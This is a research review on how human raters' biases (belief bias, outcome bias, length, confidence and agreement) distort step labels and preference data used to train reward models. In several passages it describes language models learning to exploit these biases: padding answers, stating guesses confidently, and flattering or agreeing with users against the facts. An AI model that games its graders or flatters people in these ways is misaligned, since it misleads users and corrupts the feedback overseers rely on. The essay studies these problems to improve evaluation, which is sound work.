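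Comparison is less useful for labelling steps than for judging whole answers. It removes differences in how harshly raters mark, which were a small part of the problem at NeurIPS, but not differences of opinion. It also can't establish that a step is valid, because the better of two steps may still be wrong.

Paid raters work under different conditions from referees. Most reviewers in 2014 had four papers each, and the 2021 process took four months from submission to decision. Under OpenAI's instructions, a rater should be able to confirm a good step in about 30 seconds. Unlike a crowd recruited online, referees also share training and a literature. Hurried raters without that background are unlikely to agree better than referees about whether an open-ended argument is good. They may well do better on narrow questions, such as whether a calculation is right.

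The largest difference is that a language model can be adapted to its graders much faster than students and researchers adapt to theirs. Christodoulou and Wheadon warn that if judges reward long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach it, but such adaptation takes years, and each author sees only a few judgments. A developer can adjust a language model against a reward model's scores many times in a single training run. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a conference must make errors, it should make them inconsistently, so that no one type of paper always loses. Their argument applies even more strongly to training, because a reward model learns the errors that its raters share.

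## Whether knowing the answer changes how reasoning is judged

Many raters could make the same error of judging the steps by the final answer. Psychologists have studied two versions of this error, *belief bias* (accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable) and *outcome bias* (judging a decision by how it turned out). Both could affect step labels, because DeepMind's raters could see a reference solution and OpenAI's could see the correct final answer.

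### Believable conclusions

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students to assume that everything in a short passage was true and judge whether a conclusion followed from it. Each passage contained a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. In one valid example, no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. An invalid example draws the same conclusion from the premises that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. The conclusion is still believable, but it doesn't follow, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette.

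The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument in three experiments.

| Argument | Conclusion | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid | Believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. In the second, one group saw only the premises, without the surrounding passage, and the bias toward believable conclusions remained. In the third, the instructions told students twice to answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the statements given, but they still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

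These arguments most closely resemble a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. The valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions suggest the opposite danger, that raters who know an answer is wrong will reject sound steps before the real mistake. This does more harm when raters stop labelling at the first error they mark, because they never reach the real one.

Evans and colleagues also recorded 48 of the students thinking aloud. On about a quarter of the problems, a student mentioned a premise before the conclusion. In these cases, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 54% of the time, compared with 73% when they mentioned only the conclusion and 78% when they started with the conclusion and then turned to the premises. The students chose their own approach, so those who began with the premises may have been better at logic. Still, the result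 is a reason to let raters read the steps before they see the answer. A screenshot published by Lightman and colleagues shows the correct answer in brackets after the problem, above the model's steps.

### Worse reasoning or a lower bar

A believable conclusion could make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Alternatively, they could reason just as well but demand less before saying "valid". Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which assumes that each argument seems more or less strong to a person, who accepts it if its strength passes a certain bar. In the simplest version, the ability to tell the two kinds of argument apart is

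d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A person who can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of 0, wherever the bar is.

For the 64 students in the second experiment, the formula gives a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. By this measure, believable conclusions did make the students worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. But the calculation pools students who may have differed in ability and in how readily they accepted an argument as valid, which can distort the result.

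Later research with more people mostly supports the other explanation. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 studies with 993 participants and allowed for differences between people and between arguments. They estimated people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones at 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with almost completely overlapping margins of error. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, likewise found in two experiments that people needed less evidence to accept a believable conclusion but were no worse at distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

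A lower bar for accepting arguments is enough to seriously harm labels, even if the rater's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones (d′) stays the same. For example, a rater with a d′ of 0.65 who accepts 50% of valid arguments will also accept 26% of invalid ones. If a right answer lowers the bar until the rater accepts 80% of valid arguments, the rater will accept 58% of invalid ones.

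If a right answer only lowers the rater's standard for reasoning, the rater can still tell which of two solutions with the right answer is better, because the same lower standard applies to both. Comparing such pairs would then avoid much of the problem. If a right answer also weakens the rater's own reasoning, comparison will help less.

The average result may not apply to expert raters. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes earlier work by Trippas and others in which believability also affected accuracy when people of higher cognitive ability judged complex syllogisms with unlimited time. Those conditions are closer to a mathematician checking an olympiad proof than to a student answering quickly.

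### Good decisions that turn out badly

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey tested whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge the thinking behind it. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind this decision and others on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating for the bypass decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

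Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect the ratings. Four believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet all four had given higher average ratings to decisions that turned out well. So a rater's assurance that knowing the answer made no difference is weak evidence.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles with fully stated odds. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when told he won and −6.5 when told he lost.

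In the last experiment, the worse decision had the better outcome. Members of a university class on decision-making read about a fellow student who twice chose a deck of cards for them both. A red card won each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one, so the student who lost had chosen better than the student who won. But after hearing about a winner, 13 of 29 people became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. After hearing about a loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

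Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could adjust a rating to be consistent with an earlier one. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and they too rated successes higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most people thought the outcome should count, which suggests that developers can't assume raters will set the answer aside unless instructed to.

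Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither study included a group that didn't learn the outcome. The results therefore can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

### When the answer is real evidence

Mathematics differs from these gambles because a rater can learn something about the reasoning from the answer. If the answer key is correct, a wrong final answer means the solution contains a mistake. A right answer only makes a mistake less likely, and how much less depends on the problems. In the *ProcessBench* collection, solutions with right answers rarely contained wrong steps on grade-school problems but often did on olympiad-level problems. After seeing a right answer, a rater can fairly safely check the steps less closely on the grade-school problems, but not on the olympiad-level ones.

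Withholding the answer also has a drawback, because a rater who has misread a problem may reject a good solution. OpenAI showed its raters the answer to help them notice such misunderstandings.

Few solutions in the second phase of PRM800K reached the right answer. The researchers had included some of these on purpose, and others were there because the automatic grader had made a mistake. Raters therefore seldom had to decide whether a right answer rested on a faulty step, where belief bias would do the most harm.

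One of OpenAI's results suggests that the raters' labels were still useful for solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. Lightman and colleagues used the large reward model trained on those labels to classify whole solutions as correct or incorrect, then trained smaller reward models on its classifications. The smaller models did noticeably better than models trained on the answer key, which the researchers attribute to more accurate classification of such solutions. So the large model had probably learned to reject at least some of them, even though its raters had known the answers. But the test counted correct final answers, which is only indirect evidence of how well the large model recognised faulty steps.

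### What a reward model would learn

Here is an invented example of how the bias could enter a reward model. Raters catch 80% of faulty steps in solutions with wrong answers, but only 50% in solutions with right answers. The faults are of two kinds. Arithmetic slips lead to a wrong answer 95% of the time. Unproved guesses, such as assuming that a pattern in the first few cases will continue, lead to a wrong answer only 20% of the time.

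| Fault | Share before wrong answers | Share before right answers | How often raters accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 21.5% |
| Unproved guess | 20% | 80% | 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 44% |

The process reward model isn't given the answer key. It scores each step from the problem and the solution up to that point, so if it can't predict how a solution will end, it learns the raters' average score for each kind of fault, about 0.22 for slips and 0.44 for guesses. The raters were no worse at spotting guesses than slips when the answer was the same. The model scores guesses higher only because they lead to a wrong answer less often, so the step labels have introduced some outcome supervision.

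This tolerance can change which solution the developer selects. Suppose each sound step scores 0.95 and the developer multiplies the step scores. A four-step solution with one guess scores 0.95³ × 0.44 = 0.38, while a sound 20-step solution scores only 0.36. If raters had caught 80% of guesses regardless of the answer, the four-step solution would have scored 0.17, and a sound solution of up to 34 steps would have ranked above it.

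A reward model that can predict from the text whether a solution will reach the right answer will reproduce the raters' bias more exactly. It will score a guess at 0.50 in a solution that leads to a right answer and 0.20 in one that leads to a wrong answer.

OpenAI's way of selecting solutions would reduce the bias in this example. If 90% of the labelled guesses came from solutions with wrong answers, raters would accept only 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 23% of them, and the reward model would become almost as strict about guesses as about slips. This works only if guesses look alike in solutions with right and wrong answers. The training data would also contain few examples of any fault that rarely leads to a wrong answer, so the reward model might not learn to recognise it.

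### Asking raters for reasons

Employers can hold people responsible for their results or for how they reached them, which psychologists call *process accountability*. A company that checks raters' step labels against gold labels holds them responsible for results. If most of the test items end in wrong answers, a rater who relies heavily on the answer can still do well. Asking raters to justify each label would be a form of process accountability.

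Evans and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanations are enough. Among students who read the full passages, the group that explained each decision afterwards and the group that gave no explanation each accepted 63% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while the group that thought aloud while deciding accepted 75%. With 16 students in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that explaining helped.

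The explanations often seemed to justify a decision made on other grounds. Across all three experiments, students who rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises 19% of the time, compared with 68% for those who accepted it. They mentioned irrelevant information more often, 63% of the time versus 26%. A company that collects reasons would therefore have to check that the reasons are about the step itself. The students faced no consequences for a poor explanation, so the experiment is not a full test of accountability.

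Directing raters' attention before they judge may work better. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when they first had to consider the decision-maker's intentions. Raters could similarly be asked to write down what a step needs to establish before deciding whether it succeeds.

### An experiment with the answer hidden

DeepMind and OpenAI each gave all their raters the same kind of help, so their labels can't show how knowing the correct answer affected raters' judgments. An experiment could measure this by varying both whether the solution's answer is right and whether raters see the answer key.

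A suitable example is the well-known puzzle of finding the largest number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on its edge. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A model might write, "The number of regions doubles with each extra point." This unproved guess gives the right answer for five points, 16, but the wrong answer for six, 32 instead of 31.

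Researchers could give some raters the five-point problem and others the six-point problem, with the same faulty step in both solutions. Half of each group would see the correct answer and half would not:

| | Key hidden | Key shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Five points, right answer** | Does the rater catch the guess? | Does the right answer make the rater more lenient? |
| **Six points, wrong answer** | Does the rater catch the guess? | Does the wrong answer make the rater stricter? |

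The hidden-key groups provide the comparison that the outcome bias studies lack. The experiment would need many problems of this kind, mostly less familiar ones, because a rater who already knows the puzzle effectively has the key. It would also need sound solutions, to show whether raters without the key reject more good steps. Researchers could then use the rates of accepting faulty steps and rejecting sound ones to calculate whether the key changes raters' ability to tell the two apart or only how strict they are.

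The experiment does not need to be large. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of faults caught takes about 36 independent judgments per group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290. In practice, the experiment would need more judgments than this, because several judgments by the same rater are not independent.

If seeing the answer key does make raters lenient, developers could have them label the steps without it, then show it to them and let them revise their labels. Raters could still use the key to correct a misreading. By keeping both sets of labels, the developer could see which objections a rater dropped after learning that the answer was right, and a second rater could check those steps without seeing the answer.

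## How length, fluency and confidence sway raters

Hiding the answer key would stop raters from judging steps by the result, but the model's writing style could still sway them. A language model can state a guess as confidently as a proof and pad a weak argument to any length, so raters who trust confident or long text will reward qualities that have little to do with reasoning.

### Why raters use style as evidence

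Raters can see within seconds that a text is long, grammatical and confidently worded, but checking a claim can take minutes. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid raters £0.60 for each pair of model responses they checked for errors. Raters earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read a prompt and two responses, answer at least seven questions about each response, and look up doubtful facts on Wikipedia or Google.

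Stylistic features such as length are sometimes good evidence of quality. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) measured how well a description of a photograph distinguishes it from 5,000 others. Longer descriptions did this better when people wrote them, but not when a language model did. People who write more usually have more to say, but a model can add words without adding information.

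Readers also rely on cues that carry no information about truth. Hosking and colleagues cite research on speech in which listeners found non-native speakers less credible. In writing, *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Bad grammar is easier to notice than a false statement in good prose.

### Missed errors in assertive text

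In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had crowd workers check 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. A separate group scored the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Agreement on the errors, measured by AC1 rather than kappa, ranged from 0.64 for factual mistakes to 0.94 for refusals to answer. Refusals lowered the quality scores most, while factual mistakes had much less effect.

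The researchers included some responses written for a different prompt. Raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request, so a summary of the wrong article should not have lost marks for accuracy just because it was irrelevant. Raters still marked these responses down for factual errors, and even for contradicting themselves. Their low opinion of the whole response apparently affected their ratings of its separate qualities, which psychologists call a *halo effect*.

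The second experiment varied style directly. Five models wrote 1,500 texts, some under a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others under one to sound cautious and uncertain. Two more instructions asked for simple or complex language. These instructions could change how many mistakes the models actually made, so the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals, which the uncertain tone made much more common.

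| Hidden instruction | Raters' figure | Researchers' figure | Raters' as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Raters judged the authoritative texts the most accurate and the uncertain texts the least. But the researchers counted the fewest errors in the uncertain texts, and errors were about twice as common in the authoritative ones. The uncertain texts were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

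The researchers' percentages come from small samples, apparently 6 of 48 uncertain texts and 14 of 57 authoritative ones, so the rise in real errors could be due to chance. But even if the real error rate had stayed the same, the raters' figure should not have fallen by more than two-thirds. More worryingly, the researchers testing the hypothesis also supplied the expert verdicts, which they concede are not strictly unbiased.

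Complex language seemed to hide repetition, though it did not hide factual errors in the same way. The researchers found needless repetition in 15.2% of the complex texts, while the raters found it in 3.2%. The figures were 10.5% and 1.2% for the authoritative texts, and 5.1% and 3.2% for texts written without an instruction. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, so the effort of looking things up can't fully explain what the raters missed. This matters for step labels because many faulty steps can also be spotted from the text alone.

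Raters' scores for assertiveness correlated with their scores for overall quality at 0.68, and their scores for complexity did so at 0.53. A well-informed answer may also sound more assertive, so these correlations don't show that tone raised the quality scores. The two correlations also overlap, because raters found simply worded texts less assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause, and their effect on quality scores was smaller. Authoritative and complex texts scored slightly higher than the rest, and uncertain texts scored lowest.

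Later studies found that confidence also sways ordinary readers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Answers labelled as high confidence received an average rating of 3.77, and those labelled as low confidence received 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

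But a more confident response is not always more convincing. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted how strongly people held their views, but led fewer people to switch sides.

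### How a slight preference for length grows

Early work on length bias looked mainly at reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined human judgments of pairs of long answers to open-ended questions. Raters slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them in 55.7% of pairs. But when a reward model trained on these judgments scored several answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average.

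The reward model was unsure about most pairs. When it was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, even on pairs where the raters had picked the shorter one. Length is easy to learn and helps a little, on average, in predicting raters' choices, while their other reasons vary from pair to pair and are hard to learn.

Singhal and colleagues then trained a language model to raise these scores, and its answers grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in score remained. Length mattered less on technical questions, where the preferences came from readers' upvotes and 53% of the improvement remained.

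The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, while the model trained with the learned reward model did so in 58%. Other language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer answers, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text and won only 48% of the time.

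### Do raters want length or content?

A preference for longer answers in ordinary data does not show that raters like length itself. Researchers have tried to vary length and content separately, and raters do better than reward models in these tests.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be wordier, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's preference (0.36). Yet in the data used to train such reward models, when only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Lists may often accompany better answers in that data, and a reward model that learns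 to score lists higher will then do so even where they add nothing.

The image descriptions gave a similar result. At matched lengths, the 30 people whom Kapur and colleagues recruited preferred denser descriptions to padded ones. For a photograph of three girls playing a video game, a padded description took 23 words to say only that, while a denser one added that they were young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii. This was a fairly easy test because the padded descriptions were written to add no information.

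Experts judging difficult material did less well. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared drafts of legal work that a language model had been told to make excellent, good or intermediate. The better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the researchers kept the excellent draft and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version was to have about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 such pairs. They preferred the excellent draft 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

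The researchers split the preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If length helps the longer draft equally in both rounds, then in percentage points

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so the lawyers would choose the excellent draft 57% of the time if the drafts were equally long. The 95% confidence interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers may have been barely or moderately sensitive to differences other than length.

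Lawyers may have preferred the longer drafts for their content, since a longer draft has more room for exceptions and fallback arguments. The original data count slightly against this explanation. Lawyers chose the longer, better draft 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If they had been rewarding extra content, the increase would probably have been clearer.

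In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians who compared medical answers and also scored them on separate criteria. Preferred answers were longer, and a statistical model based on length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than one based on accuracy and harmlessness (0.588 versus 0.551, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing). The researchers conclude that surface features outweigh safety.

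That conclusion goes too far. Completeness is hardly a surface feature of medical advice, since an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign. The two sets of features also overlap heavily, since a model using both, along with signs of refusal and referral, reached only 0.731. Clinicians chose an answer they had rated as less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons. In another 36.9%, they had rated the two answers equally accurate, so they must have chosen on some other basis. The 2.1% may be too low, though, because the same clinician supplied both the preference and the accuracy scores, and may have rated an answer as more accurate because they liked it. Hosking's raters showed the reverse effect with the misplaced responses.

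Longer explanations can also be less useful. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students who had expressed confusion showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding, even after controlling for length. The study was observational, so the tutor may simply have written more to the students who were most confused.

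### Correcting scores for style

If style affects people's choices, a ranking can try to estimate its effect and remove it. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula that turns these votes into scores:

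logit P(A preferred) = (θ_A − θ_B) + β · (difference in style features).

Logit P means ln(P / (1 − P)), θ is a model's strength, and β is the effect of style, which the fitting procedure estimates from the votes. Setting β to 0 gives the formula that reward models use. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives a style difference of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

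Suppose model A always writes 600 tokens, model B always writes 200, and visitors prefer A 60% of the time. The logit of 0.60 is 0.41, and the length difference divided by the combined length is 400 ÷ 800 = 0.5. If β is 1.2, length adds 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 to the logit, which leaves θ_A − θ_B = 0.41 − 0.60 = −0.19. The formula therefore predicts that visitors would choose A only 45% of the time at equal lengths, so B ranks higher after the adjustment.

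The votes on these two models alone cannot determine β, because A's answer is always longer, so any split between strength and length would fit the votes equally well. The estimate has to come from other comparisons, in which the same models' answers vary in length.

The correction changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered more than headings, lists or bold type. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

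The method's weakness is that longer answers may really be better. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more useful. β then measures partly style and partly quality, and the correction removes both. If half of the length effect in the example above reflected content that visitors were right to value, the correction should have been 0.30 instead of 0.60. A would still rank first, with a lead of 0.11 and a predicted 53% of the votes. The votes can't be used to tell which correction is right, so Li and colleagues propose randomised trials.

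Reward models raise the same difficulty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether zero correlation between length and reward is the right target, since people often value thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower target, that wordiness alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It tests this on school mathematics questions, each with a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer. This target avoids penalising useful detail, but testing it requires an answer key, so it doesn't help with the open-ended arguments where style is hardest to separate from substance.

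### Judging one step at a time

Style has fewer ways to sway raters when they label individual reasoning steps. Each step is short, raters don't have to choose between a long text and a brief one, and they judge whether the step is correct rather than whether the answer is pleasing.

Hosking's raters, too, answered narrow questions, giving yes-or-no verdicts on a specific kind of error, but they still missed more of these errors in authoritative text. The misplaced responses also suggest that a rater impressed by a solution's opening steps may check the later ones less carefully. One of Microsoft's raters similarly described giving a web agent credit because its workflow looked methodical.

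Splitting a judgment by criterion has had mixed results. When *Style Over Substance* had evaluators score accuracy and other qualities separately, language models' judgments improved but crowd workers' did not improve significantly. When the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* scored drafts with detailed rubrics, their scores favoured the better draft only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% when they chose between two drafts. Since the better draft was almost always longer, the rubrics may have made the lawyers less sensitive to length, to quality or to both. Yang and colleagues' estimate of 57% for drafts of equal length is close to the rubric figure, which is consistent with less sensitivity to length, but the two numbers come from different sets of comparisons.

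None of these experiments varied the style of individual reasoning steps while keeping their logic fixed. Such a test would need careful wording, because changing a step's tone can change what it claims. In the puzzle about regions in a circle, "the number of regions doubles with each extra point" is false, but "the number has doubled so far" is true, so raters should prefer the more cautious version. A fair test of tone would add or remove only phrases such as "clearly" or "it follows at once", which don't change the mathematical claim.

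If longer steps received better labels in PRM800K, the raters could have been following their instructions rather than favoring length. OpenAI told them to reject steps that they would need pencil and paper to confirm, and a step that shows its working is longer than one that only states a result.

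## Whether raters reward reasoning that agrees with them

A rater who ignores length and tone may still favour a reply because it agrees with the user or with the rater. Researchers call a language model *sycophantic* if it agrees with or flatters its users when the facts do not warrant it. A common explanation is that the model learned to do this from raters. Most of the evidence concerns agreement with the user. Fewer studies have measured agreement with the rater's own politics or morals, which matters more for arguments that cannot be checked against a known answer.

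### What early preference data rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowd workers' preferences from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs, and then predicted the workers' choices from a weighted sum of these features. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

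No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs would win at most about 56% of the time, all else equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful replies were also more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether raters would choose a false reply that agreed with the user over a true one that didn't. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and another that explained the mistake. Five crowd workers compared the two without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper shows how often they chose the false reply only in a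 chart, and calls the share "non-negligible". The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false reply higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

The crowd workers had not written the prompts, so the false replies did not flatter them. The workers may have found the false argument convincing or already believed its conclusion. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make a label unreliable.

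### Advice that takes the user's side

People may be less impartial when the advice is about them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 804 people a dispute from an online forum whose readers had blamed the person who posted it. Participants imagined being that person and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

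In both experiments, participants rated the replies about 9% higher in quality when the AI took their side, a difference of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. Their trust in the AI's competence was 6% higher in the imagined disputes and 8% higher in the real ones. Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often with both versions of the AI, so few seem to have noticed that one was built to agree with them. The version of the paper published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), has three experiments with 2,405 participants.

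The comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to condemn users even if they had behaved well, so part of the 9% may reflect a dislike of unfair criticism.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used milder comparisons, giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, the soft-sycophantic one to be supportive and disagree gently, and the hard-sycophantic one to agree even against the facts. The baseline had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions (content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one persona.

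The table shows how participants rated the personas on five-point scales, relative to the objective persona. Accuracy comes from a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to change its answers to factual questions.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
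| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Without pressure, all four personas scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge, so the large differences in accuracy came from giving in to pressure. Participants liked the objective persona least and trusted it less than the baseline, but they did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the baseline. One reason may be that the baseline was already agreeable. It sided with the user 71.7% of the time on one set of two-choice opinion questions.

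The policy questions have no correct answer, so the ratings don't show that people preferred false answers. The personas differed in warmth as well as agreement, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. In their other study, 198 people asked a persona for comments on emails they had written. Users of the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but the final emails were no better.

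Raters can also fail to notice that a reply agrees with the user. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI replies to people in distress and distinguished comforting them from endorsing their account of who was to blame. A majority of lay raters found endorsement in only 60% of the replies where two clinically trained annotators had both found it. Replies written as a friend endorsed the user's account more often than replies written as a therapist, yet lay raters considered them about equally helpful. Training a reward model on such ratings would do little to make it penalise endorsement.

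### A weaker preference in three larger collections

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a language model judge both the user's claims and the replies. It scored each reply's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. The table's final column is calculated from their published shares.

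| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply chosen, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gaps look small partly because so many pairs were tied. Where the replies differed, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in two of the collections. Singhal and colleagues found a slightly weaker preference for longer answers, which grew once a reward model learned it. Unlike Sharma's analysis, these figures are not adjusted for other qualities of the replies.

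The grader is another source of uncertainty. When two other models repeated the grading, the three agreed only modestly on which reply was more validating (kappas from 0.29 to 0.41), though all three found a positive gap in every collection. Random grading errors would make a real preference look smaller.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also flagged replies that accepted a claim they should have corrected, and replies that wrongly challenged a valid one. The published shares imply that when only one of two replies wrongly agreed, Chatbot Arena's visitors chose it 55% of the time. When only one wrongly objected, they chose it 26% of the time. For HH-RLHF, the figures were 58% and 41%. People penalized unwarranted criticism more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. This fits the suspicion that Cheng's participants were partly reacting to a chatbot that condemned them.

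The preference also depended on the claim. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for four kinds:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

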